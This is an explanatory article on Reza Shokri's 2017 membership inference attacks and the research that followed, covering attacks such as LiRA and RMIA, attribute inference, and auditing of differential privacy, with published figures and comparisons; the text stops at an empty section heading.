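# Reza Shokri's influence on privacy attacks and privacy auditing in machine learning

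## The 2017 membership inference experiments

Reza Shokri is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who works on data privacy. He is first author on the paper that introduced membership inference attacks on machine learning models. A membership inference attack (MIA) is a procedure for deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members, and the rest are non-members.

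Shokri came to machine learning from the study of location data. His doctoral thesis at the Swiss university EPFL, *Quantifying and Protecting Location Privacy* (2013), proposed measuring phone users' privacy by the average error of an adversary who tries to work out where they are. Tests on real location traces showed that two popular privacy measures, k-anonymity and entropy, did not track the adversary's success. Vitaly Shmatikov, who was on the thesis jury, later became a co-author, and Shokri lists a 2015 paper they wrote together on deep learning. According to RSA Conference's *Reza Shokri*, he was a researcher at Cornell before joining NUS. NUS School of Computing's *Reza Shokri* lists him as Dean's Chair Associate Professor and includes a 2021 Test-of-Time Award for his early location work.

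Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wrote *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* while working at Cornell Tech in New York. The other authors were Congzheng Song and Shmatikov, and the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017.

### Why membership matters

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, for example to work out the right dose of a medicine. Someone who has a patient's clinical record and finds out that the hospital trained the model on it learns that the patient has the disease.

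*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) argues that membership inference can reveal a secret even though the attacker must already have the record, because belonging to a group can itself be the secret, as in the hospital case. It adds that membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, which makes it a convenient first check for worse leaks such as the recovery of training data.

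Shokri and colleagues also limited their definition of a leak to what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about others in the same population. If a model captures a true correlation between a visible trait and the genetic risk of a disease, anyone can apply that correlation to people whose data the model's owner never had. They excluded such inferences because no owner of a useful model can prevent them.

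The question was older and came from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people. At each of hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ, they took the person's own value Y (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of a variant the person carries), the frequency M of the variant in the mixture, and its frequency Pop in a reference population of similar ancestry. They computed |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|, which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. A single position provides almost no information, but the small differences add up over so many positions. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor without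 a false positive.

Genome studies often published such frequencies for their participants, partly to mask individual data. The finding meant that people could use the frequencies to work out who had taken part. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by tightening access, as *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* recounts.

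Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as "essentially the same" as detecting one person's data in published statistics, and they thank the privacy theorist Adam Smith for explaining the existing attacks on such statistics. Their own contribution was to attack a trained model of unknown structure. Homer and colleagues could write down how one person's DNA shifts an average, but nobody can do the same for how one shopping history shifts the output of a model on Google's servers, so Shokri and colleagues used machine learning to find the test. Gaucher and colleagues, Smith among them, call the paper "pivotal" for showing how to attack large neural networks from the outside, although the networks that the 2017 team built themselves were small, with one hidden layer, or two convolutional layers for images.

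### How the attack works

The attack exploits differences between a model's output on its training data and its output on other records. A common cause is overfitting, which means the model does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. The models in the paper are classifiers, which return a probability for each class a record could belong to. These probabilities tend to be more accurate and more concentrated on a single class for records in the training data.

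The attacker can submit records to the target model and read the probabilities it returns, but cannot look inside it. The attacker therefore has to find out how the target's output looks on records it was trained on, without knowing any of those records. Shokri and colleagues got around this by building imitations of the target, which they called "shadow models", whose training data they did know.

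1. Gather data that resembles the target's training data, and train several reference models on known samples of it. Use the target's own training algorithm or, if that is secret, the same commercial service.
2. Query each reference model with its own training records and with an equal number of records from outside its training set. Label the outputs "in" or "out" accordingly.
3. Sort the labelled outputs by the true class of the record, and train one attack classifier per class to tell "in" from "out". The separation helps because the pattern of probabilities depends heavily on the class.
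4. Submit the record of interest to the target, and pass the resulting probabilities to the attack classifier for that record's class, which returns "in" or "out".

Depending on the dataset, the team trained between 10 and 100 reference models. More of them make the attack more accurate and more expensive.

Step 1 is hard for an outsider, who may have no data like the target's. Shokri and colleagues tried three ways to get such data and compared them by precision and recall. Precision is the share of records the attack labels as members that really are members. Recall, also known as the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies.

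The least demanding way to produce training data for the shadow models requires only query access to the target model. The attacker starts with a random record and changes some of its fields, keeping the change if the target's probability for the chosen class does not fall. The attacker repeats this until the probability is high enough, and hopes that records the target classifies with high probability resemble its training data. For shopping records, each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. Shokri and his coauthors warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images because there are too many possible inputs to explore.

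An attacker who knows some population statistics can build records by drawing each field independently according to how common its values are. On the shopping records, precision was 0.935 when the reference models were trained on real data, 0.896 with records built by querying, and 0.795 with records built from statistics. Recall, however, was only 0.526 with the query-built records, against 0.99 for the other two. For a few classes with very little training data, precision was below 0.1.

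The attacker's remaining option is to use imperfect real data, which the team simulated by altering a random 10% or 20% of the fields in location records. The attack's precision fell from 0.678 with clean data to 0.666 with 10% of fields altered and 0.613 with 20%, so the attacker does not need exact knowledge of the training data.

### What the experiments found

For each experiment, the team randomly drew the target's training set and a separate test set of the same size from one dataset. They then ran the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 0.5. Because the draw was random, the two groups differed systematically only in membership, so a score well above 0.5 must come from the target's training.

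The shopping data recorded which of 600 products each customer had bought over a year. The team clustered the customers into between 2 and 100 shopping styles, and the target model had to predict each customer's style. For the Texas hospital stays, the target model had to predict the patient's main procedure from among the 100 most frequent. The other datasets held Foursquare check-ins from Bangkok, census records (Adult) and images of handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives the results for target models trained by Google's Prediction API, which built a model from a user's uploaded data without disclosing the model's type.

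| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
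| MNIST | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |

On the purchase data with 100 classes, the attack had a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.935. With equal numbers of members and non-members, these figures imply a false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members, of about 7%. This is a strong result, but the precision depends on the even split. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the same error rates would mean that about seven out of eight records labeled as members were non-members. On the location data, recall was 0.98 and precision was 0.678, so the attack also labeled nearly half of the non-members as members.

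Precision varied considerably between classes. For the hospital data, it was above 0.7 in half of the classes and above 0.85 in more than 20 of them. Precision also varied by service. On the purchase data with 100 classes, median precision across classes was 0.94 for Google, 0.74 for Amazon's machine learning service in its default setting, and 0.84 for Amazon with more passes over the training data and stronger regularisation.

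Overfitting accounts for much of this pattern. The attack did little better than guessing on Adult, MNIST and the two-class purchases, where test accuracy was close to training accuracy. But Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting is not the only cause. On the 100-class purchases, the default Amazon model had an accuracy of 0.941 on its training data and 0.468 on test data, a wider gap than the Google model's, yet it leaked less. Similarly, the location model and the 50-class purchase model are about equally overfitted, but attack precision is 0.678 for the location model and 0.860 for the purchase model. The researchers attributed these differences to the type and structure of the model, the number of classes and the diversity of the training data.

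More classes give the attacker more probabilities to read, and Shokri and his co-authors argue that a model with many classes has to retain more detail about its training data. But in the purchase series, test accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes increased, so the series cannot separate the effect of having more classes from that of overfitting.

Shmatikov later described overfitting and memorisation as "a symptom of a bigger problem" in the CITP Blog post *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*. He argued that developers judge a model by its test accuracy, but a deep network can reach high test accuracy without using all its capacity, so they should also ask what else it has learned.

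The main weakness of the experiments is the quality of the target models. The most striking precision, between 0.97 and 1, came from attacks on networks that the team trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Even with the largest training set, the network's test accuracy was 0.2, and few people would deploy a classifier that gets four in five images wrong. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and a test accuracy of 0.6, median precision was between 0.71 and 0.78. The experiments are good evidence that commercial services could produce leaky models without warning their customers. They are much weaker evidence about models that generalise well, because the attack mostly failed on those models, and a stronger attack might still find leakage in them. Later researchers built several stronger attacks.

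### Defences and the attack as a measure

Shokri and colleagues tested defences, some of which only restrict the model's output, on neural networks they trained themselves. On the purchase dataset with 100 classes, the attack was 92% accurate against an unprotected model. Returning only the three largest probabilities did not change the attack's accuracy, and rounding the probabilities to one digit reduced it to 89%. When the model returned only the most likely label, the attack was still 66% accurate, because models mislabel members and non-members in different ways.

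Regularisation, which discourages overfitting during training, was more effective. The team used a standard form that penalises large parameters. On the purchase data, a moderate penalty lowered attack accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77 and raised the target model's test accuracy from 0.66 to 0.72, improving both privacy and usefulness. The strongest penalty cut attack accuracy to 0.53, barely above guessing, but test accuracy fell to 0.63. On the hospital data, a strong penalty cut attack accuracy from 0.83 to 0.52 but reduced test accuracy much more, from 0.55 to 0.35.

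Shokri and his co-authors concluded that their attack was robust against these defences overall. That is fair for the trimmed outputs but seems too strong for regularisation, at least on the purchases data, where regularisation gave almost complete protection against this particular attack and lowered test accuracy by three points. Customers of Google's service could not have applied it, however, because the service had no settings for them to change.

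A differentially private (DP) training procedure guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any resulting model only slightly. A number called epsilon limits the size of that change, and a smaller epsilon means a stricter guarantee. An attacker who sees only the model can then infer little about whether a record was used, because training without it would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. Shokri and colleagues noted that differential privacy limits attacks like theirs by definition, but that a small epsilon may greatly reduce accuracy. They did not test a differentially private model.

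They also proposed that developers use the attack to measure how much a model leaks, to compare services before choosing one, or to check whether a new defence works. Shokri's thesis had similarly measured location privacy by the adversary's performance.

In July 2018, the paper was one of two to receive the Caspar Bowden Award for research in privacy enhancing technologies. Shokri said that an attacker's precision could reach 90%, compared with 50% for guessing, and called this "a shockingly low level of data privacy" (NUS School of Computing, *Assistant Professor Reza Shokri wins prestigious award for privacy research*, 2018).

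## Tests on models trained for the purpose, and the NUS group

Most later studies of membership inference kept the basic 2017 design. The tester trains the target model on a random part of a dataset, and so knows which records are members and can check each of the attack's answers. Researchers changed the attack and how they scored it.

### A threshold on the loss

The first big change to the attack came from Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017). *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* dropped reference models and used only the target model's loss on the record. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and right. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker submits the record once and calls it a member if the loss is below a threshold. On deep image networks,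 this came close to the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' 2017 attack, with much less computation and less knowledge of the data.

Yeom and colleagues measured an attack's success as its TPR minus its FPR. They proved that for some simple attacks this difference is directly proportional to the gap between the model's average loss on new data and on training data, so overfitting is enough to make a model leak. They also showed that overfitting isn't necessary, because someone who tampers with the training software can produce a model that generalises well but whose training examples can still be identified by anyone who knows the trick. This example involves sabotage, so we can learn little from it about how much a model trained without tampering leaks when it generalises well.

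### Objections to the scoring

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, objected to testing on equal numbers of members and non-members. In an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients a hospital admitted with symptoms, and the non-members everyone else in the city. When members are that rare, false alarms can far outnumber correctly flagged members. For the 2017 purchase result, if 1% of candidates were members, only about 13% of the flagged records would be members.

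An attack that finds fewer members but makes far fewer false alarms does better. Among 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are members, an attack with a TPR of 11.45% at an FPR of 0.01% misses almost nine in ten members. But it flags about 115 members and only about 10 non-members, so about 92% of the candidates it flags are members.

Jayaraman and colleagues still found evidence of a threat. Their attack makes small random changes to a record and counts how often the loss rises, on the theory that training leaves members near a low point of the loss. Combined with thresholds on the loss itself, the attack identified members with high precision even where they were scarce.

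In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected to judging attacks by average accuracy. They compared a hypothetical attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses on everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. AUC has a similar flaw, because more than half of it can come from false positive rates above 50%, which no practical attacker would accept.

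The loss threshold was a bad case of this. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, it was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest, only 48% were members. It recognised non-members well, because a high loss almost always meant the model had not trained on the image, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Unlike precision, these rates do not depend on how common members are, which the attacker often doesn't know.

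Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), accounts for some images being easy for any model. The attacker trains many reference models, half with the candidate record and half without, and records the probability p that each gives to the correct class. The transformation log(p/(1 − p)) makes these values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not, then checks whether the target's value is more likely under the first curve or the second. For a fixed FPR, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test if the two distributions are known, but LiRA only approximates them.

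At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. It trains reference models, as the 2017 paper did, but uses them to measure how hard each record is to fit instead of to train an attack classifier. Carlini and colleagues took the idea of measuring each record's difficulty from several papers written after the 2017 one, and the likelihood-ratio test from statistics.

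### The NUS group's attacks

Shokri's group was working on the same problem at the same time. In *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) treated every attack as a hypothesis test of whether the target model was trained on the record. Their paper first appeared a month before LiRA, and a later version compares the two attacks.

They pointed out that attack scores can measure different things, depending on what the tester holds fixed. If the tester draws a new training set, model and record each time, the score measures the average leakage of the training method. If the model is fixed, the score measures that model's leakage, which is what a company wants to know before a release. If the record is fixed and the training sets are new each time, the score measures the risk to that person. The strictest version fixes both the record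 and the rest of the data, possibly choosing the worst case, and comes close to the definition of differential privacy. Two studies can therefore report different success rates without contradicting each other.

Ye and colleagues also built new attacks. Attack P, which needs no reference models, compares the target model's loss on the candidate record with its losses on known non-members. This lets the tester choose the FPR in advance, and the attack matched or outperformed 2017-style attacks. Attack R calculates the share of reference models that give the record a lower probability than the target does. Ye and colleagues reported that its AUC was higher than LiRA's and its TPR at low FPRs was similar. But Shokri's group later wrote that Attack R has little power at low FPRs even when computation is plentiful.

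That verdict comes from Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, who introduced the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA). It compares the candidate record x with many records z from the general population. For each pair, it compares how likely training was to produce the target model θ with x in the data and with z in its place. Bayes' rule turns this into quantities that an outsider can estimate:

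LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x|θ) is the probability that the target model assigns to x's correct class, and Pr(x) is the average probability that the reference models assign to it. The score of x is the share of population records z for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more.

Suppose the target model gives x a probability of 0.9 and the reference models give it 0.6 on average, a ratio of 1.5. If the target gives z a probability of 0.8 and the reference models also average 0.8, the ratio for z is 1 and LR(x, z) is 1.5. This z counts as evidence that x is a member if γ is 1, but not if γ is 2. With γ at 1, the score is easy to interpret because calling every record with a score of at least 0.95 a member should wrongly flag about 5% of non-members.

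The formula also implies that if the attacker tests all candidates against one model with a single query each, a higher ratio for x can never lower its score. Apart from ties, RMIA then ranks records by how much better the target model fits them than the reference models do. The population records z set the scale of the scores, which helps in choosing a threshold, but using too few produces many ties. This is consistent with the group's own test, in which the AUC rose from 0.587 with 25 population records to 0.683 with 2,500, and then only to 0.692 with 25,000.

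The table gives their main results on two image datasets. An "online" attack trains half of its reference models on the candidate record, so it has to train new models for every new candidate. An "offline" attack uses only models trained without the candidate record.

| Reference models | Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.01% FPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 0.686 | 0.872 | 1.19% |
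| 1 | LiRA, offline | 0.532 | 0.690 | 0.48% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 0.710 | 0.898 | 2.91% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 0.670 | 0.878 | 1.38% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 0.723 | 0.910 | 4.31% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 0.720 | 0.915 | 3.39% |

With one reference model, RMIA is far ahead of LiRA. With 254, their CIFAR-10 AUCs (0.7225 and 0.7204) differ by less than the variation between target models, and LiRA has the higher AUC on CIFAR-100. The group's own figures therefore don't support its statement that RMIA beats earlier attacks in all test scenarios. The 11.45% TPR in the example of the 100,000 candidates is offline RMIA's result on CIFAR-100 with 127 reference models.

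When the non-members came from a different dataset, RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than Attack R's, and LiRA did little better than guessing. This matters for data extraction, where an attacker uses membership inference to pick out real training examples from many candidates, most of which look nothing like the training data.

### Independent comparisons

Zarifzadeh and colleagues could not reproduce LiRA's published offline results, getting a much weaker attack even with the original code. The discrepancy matters because RMIA's largest lead is over offline LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives their result some outside support. It reports an AUC of 0.556 for offline LiRA on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.552 that the NUS group got with about as many reference models. Offline LiRA therefore looks weak, and probably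 not because the NUS group ran it badly.

Other comparisons favour LiRA. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), Bai, Pradhan and colleagues at the University of Helsinki took image models pretrained on a large dataset, adapted them to a small one, and attacked them. RMIA's results varied less with the number of reference models but did not exceed LiRA's, and both attacks levelled off at about 64 reference models. Bai and colleagues also found RMIA sensitive to the choice of γ, whereas its designers had reported that small changes had little effect.

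Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models with up to a billion parameters. They tried both attacks and chose LiRA because it worked better in their setting, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the target in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset of the recommended size. Going from 128 to 256 reference models raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Training a small model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC more, from 0.620 to 0.744.

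Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, replied that Hayes and colleagues had implemented RMIA differently from the published method. They added that the two attacks perform within the margin of error of each other when there are many reference models, and that RMIA is better when there are few. Even by their account, then, RMIA's advantage is mainly that it takes less computation. That saving is still useful, since *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the need to retrain models as the main obstacle to routine audits with such attacks.

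RMIA also has some theoretical support from outside NUS. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) introduces BASE, an attack that approximates the best possible decision rule, and proves that it ranks records exactly as RMIA does when γ is 1. BASE takes less compute to run.

Jebreel and Sánchez raised a more basic doubt, about the target models. The standard CIFAR-10 target in LiRA studies is more overfitted than its accuracy suggests. It classifies 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of its test images correctly, but its average loss is 71 times higher on test images than on training images. When Jebreel and Sánchez retrained it with stronger measures against overfitting, LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they started from a network already trained on other images, it fell to 0.5%. Both changes also raised test accuracy, to 94.1% and 97.0% respectively.

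They also returned to the 2017 purchase data. The original target model, trained on 10,000 records, had a test accuracy of 0.659, while their standard network, trained on a much larger sample, reached 0.949. LiRA identified 4.5% of the standard network's training members at an FPR of 0.1%, and 0.8% with more regularisation. Much of the risk in the 2017 result evidently came from the target model being weak, though a small share of members remained exposed even in the better model.

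An outside attacker also cannot choose the threshold properly, because that requires knowing the target's members. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from reference models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. LiRA's average precision on CIFAR-10 was then 95% for the standard model but 67% for the better-regularised one. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 (7.6%) every time. The ranking of records by risk was more stable. Jebreel and Sánchez stress that unstable flags do not make any particular released model safe. They did not run RMIA, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

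### The researchers and Privacy Meter

The group's attacks are available in Privacy Meter, an open-source tool for testing how much a model leaks. Sasi Kumar Murakonda, a research assistant at NUS from 2018 to 2020, developed it with Shokri. Carlini and colleagues cited it as one of two examples of the libraries used for most privacy testing of models in production, and argued that the attacks in such libraries therefore need to be accurate. Murakonda and Aadyaa Maddi, who joined the group as an undergraduate, were among the researchers who worked on the 2021 framework and added its attacks to Privacy Meter. RMIA's code is in the same repository, and Bai and colleagues adapted it for their comparison. Privacy Meter now has competitors, including *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a library that separates the attacks from the analysis of their results so that users can combine them freely.

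Jiayuan Ye, the framework's first author, was one of Shokri's doctoral students and also works on the theory of private training. Two other doctoral students studied how privacy conflicts with other goals. Hongyan Chang, who graduated in 2025, wrote a 2021 paper with Shokri on the privacy risks of making algorithms fair. Chang also worked on auditing models that several parties train together, and on CAMIA, an attack on language models. Martin Strobel, who graduated in 2024, wrote another 2021 paper with Shokri and Yair Zick on the privacy risks of explaining a model's decisions.

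Jiashu Tao and Yao Tong, also doctoral students, have worked on changing what the attacks test for. Tao and Shokri's range membership inference (2025) tests whether the training data included any record within a range of similar ones, so a near-copy of someone's data can count as a match. Tong, Ye, Zarifzadeh and Shokri's data usage inference (2025) estimates how much of a person's dataset was used to train a model.

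InfoRMIA, also by Tao and Shokri, makes two changes to RMIA. It averages the logarithm of LR(x, z) instead of counting the records that pass a threshold, which removes the ties and reduces the number of population records needed. For language models, it scores each token (a word or part of a word) separately, comparing it with the other tokens in the vocabulary. In one of their examples, the model had mostly memorised ordinary words in the two passages with the highest overall scores, not the private details, so a test of whole passages can mislead an auditor. In October 2025 the paper listed Tao at NUS and Shokri at both NUS and Google Research.

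Milad Nasr worked with Shokri from outside NUS. Nasr, Shokri and Amir Houmansadr published a defence against membership inference in 2018 and a study of white-box attacks in 2019. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's parameters or internal computations and its output. The study covered attackers who only observe training and attackers who interfere with it, including in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, white-box access sometimes helps a little, but attacks on the output remain the standard test because they are nearly as effective and more realistic. Nasr later co-authored LiRA and the large language model study by Hayes and colleagues, which listed Nasr at Google DeepMind in 2025. Nasr also worked on audits of differential privacy.

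## Attribute inference, differential privacy audits and unlearning tests

An AUC or a true positive rate is enough to compare attacks. To test a privacy guarantee, such as a stated epsilon or a claim to have deleted someone's record, a tester also needs an exact definition of the guarantee. Differential privacy (DP) and machine unlearning have such definitions, but researchers still disagree about what counts as a leak in attribute inference.

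### Attribute inference

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and uses a model to infer a missing field. The idea is older than Shokri's paper. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on two genes. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the records of 2,644 patients and asked whether someone who knew a patient's demographic details and stable dose could work backwards to infer which versions of those genes the patient had. They called this attack model inversion.

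Their attack tries each possible value of the gene and runs the completed record through the model. It favours values that are common in the population and give a predicted dose close to the patient's actual dose. It guessed correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing from the overall frequencies. But it was only about 4 percentage points more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients. Most of the gain therefore came from the real link between genes and dose, which Shokri and colleagues excluded from their definition of a leak. Francis and Wagner conclude in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) that the 2014 study misjudged the risk for this reason.

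Yeom and colleagues built this distinction into a definition. Their "attribute advantage" is the attack's accuracy on members minus its accuracy on people from the general population. It is the counterpart of their membership advantage, TPR minus FPR, and they proved that each kind of attack can be turned into the other:

- Given an attribute attack, hide the field, let the attack guess it, and call the record a member if the guess is right. The membership advantage equals the attribute advantage.
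- Given a membership attack and a field with m possible values, fill in one value at random and accept it if the attack answers "member". The attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by m.

An attacker can do better by trying every value and choosing the most common one that passes the membership test. On the warfarin data, this beat the 2014 attack. None of the attacks could effectively infer whether a Netflix user had rated a particular film. Yeom and colleagues also found that overfitting is not enough for attribute inference. The attacker learns nothing from the model's output if the hidden field barely affects it, and does equally well on members and non-members if the field dominates it.

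In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) objected that an attacker might do as well without the model, by using imputation to fill in missing fields from statistical patterns in other data. On census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and Yeom and colleagues' attack 65%. When Jayaraman and Evans added the imputed probabilities to that attack, its accuracy rose to 83%, so the model contributed almost nothing beyond imputation.

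The result changed when the attacker had little data. In another test, the attacker picked the 100 hospital patients it judged most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what share of them were Hispanic.

| Attack | 5,000 records available | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Queries to the model | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Access to the model's internals | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

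The differences were within the margin of error with 5,000 records, but with 50 records, an attacker who could look inside the model and find the neurons most correlated with ethnicity did twice as well as imputation. The risk was the same for people outside the training data, because the attacker was learning about the population from the model.

That is not a leak under Yeom and colleagues' definition. Jayaraman and Evans count it as one because the patient is exposed whether or not their record was in the training data. Both measures are useful, but for different decisions. Comparing members with non-members shows what a person risks by contributing data. The risk to everyone from releasing the model is measured by comparing attackers who have it with attackers who don't. Differential privacy limits only the risk of contributing, and Jayaraman and Evans found that private training did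 not stop their attack. In the warfarin study, an epsilon of 1 or less did stop the inference, but probably because the added noise hid the link between genes and dose. In simulated clinical trials, models with an epsilon of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with a fixed dose.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, reply that averages hide vulnerable groups. Their attacker needs no outside data. It varies the sensitive field in a query and measures how much the model's confidence changes, which identifies groups where the field is closely tied to the model's prediction. Attacks on those groups are much more accurate. They also did better than imputation when the tie was strong, but Kabir and colleagues had strengthened it by resampling the training data, while the imputing attacker used data from the original population.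 The comparison therefore shows that imputation needs the right data, not that the model leaks anything specific to its training records.

Newer tests account for the objection. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) scores attribute inference on synthetic data against a baseline learned from separate records. Francis and Wagner train their baseline on the original data without the target person, and the tester can choose any prediction method. They also count how many people the attacker can make confident guesses about. Their measure flagged more than a quarter of the attacks the older approach had labelled safe as risky.

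The 2017 paper's contribution to attribute inference was therefore limited. The attack came from work on medical models, and imputation came from survey statistics. Yeom and colleagues used membership inference to build new attacks, and it gave them a reason to compare members with non-members.

### From an attack to a bound on epsilon

For differential privacy, the meaning of an attack result follows directly from the definition. Take one record x and a dataset D without it. Let S be the set of all trained models for which the attack answers "member". The TPR is then the probability that training on D plus x produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training on D alone does. Differential privacy requires, for every set S,

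Pr[model trained with x is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained without x is in S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure, often around 0.00001. Substituting the two rates gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose δ is 0 and an attack has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. Then ε is at least ln(50), or 3.9. If the developer had claimed an ε of 2, the claim would be false, because the TPR at that FPR could not exceed e² × 1%, or about 7.4%. Swapping the roles of the two datasets gives a second bound, ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR is the share of non-members correctly recognised and FNR is the share of members missed. This bound is only 0.7 in the example. *PrivacyGuard*, Meta's library, uses the larger of the two bounds.

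A successful attack proves that epsilon is at least some value, but a failed one does not set an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed. The bound also explains why testers care about low false positive rates. With an epsilon of 2 and equal numbers of members and non-members, the two inequalities allow an attack to be right up to 88% of the time. An attack with 70% accuracy is therefore compatible with the guarantee, but a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% would violate it.

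The rates in the formula are probabilities over many training runs, and an auditor can only estimate them. Suppose the auditor trains 200 models with the record and 200 without, and the attack flags 100 of the first group and 2 of the second. The estimated rates are again 50% and 1%, but the auditor can only conclude with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 2.5. Even if the attack made no errors on 1,000 models, half of them trained with the record, this lower bound would be no more than about 4.9. One mode of *PrivacyGuard* is less strict. It reports the highest upper confidence limit over all thresholds, so its "empirical epsilon" is an estimate of risk, not a proven lower bound.

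The guarantee also covers every possible record and dataset. An attack on ordinary records may miss a violation that affects only unusual ones, so auditors plant records, called canaries, that a model can hardly fit without memorising them. A typical canary is an image with the wrong label. If the trained model assigns that label to the image with high confidence, the canary was probably in the training data.

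### Audits with many training runs

Most audits concern DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. At each step, it computes each record's gradient, which shows how to change the model to fit that record better. It then shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total.

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) asked whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its proof guarantees. They trained models with and without poisoned records and tested whether the models could be told apart. They designed the records so that gradient clipping would not remove their effect. If the datasets differ in k records and δ is 0, dividing the measured lower bound on epsilon by k gives a lower bound for a single record. Using data poisoning to measure the privacy of a particular algorithm was new,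 though others had already linked poisoning to differential privacy.

In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Milad Nasr and colleagues compared attackers of increasing power, from those who can only query the finished model to those who see every update and insert their own gradients. Weaker attackers fell well short of the theoretical limit, but the most powerful one, who also chose the dataset, came close to it, so the limit can't be tightened much under the proof's assumptions.

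That left open whether only contrived datasets leak so much. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) got tight estimates on ordinary datasets with two training runs instead of thousands. They used the known form of the noise in DP-SGD and observed every update, each of which provides a fresh measurement, whereas earlier audits treated the algorithm as a black box. They also used the method to look for errors in software and urged developers to include it in their routine tests.

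Some auditors still repeat their tests many times. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) examines four published private training methods, one update at a time, with 10,000 trials for each result. It uses small datasets because a record's largest possible effect is easier to detect in them.

### Audits with one training run

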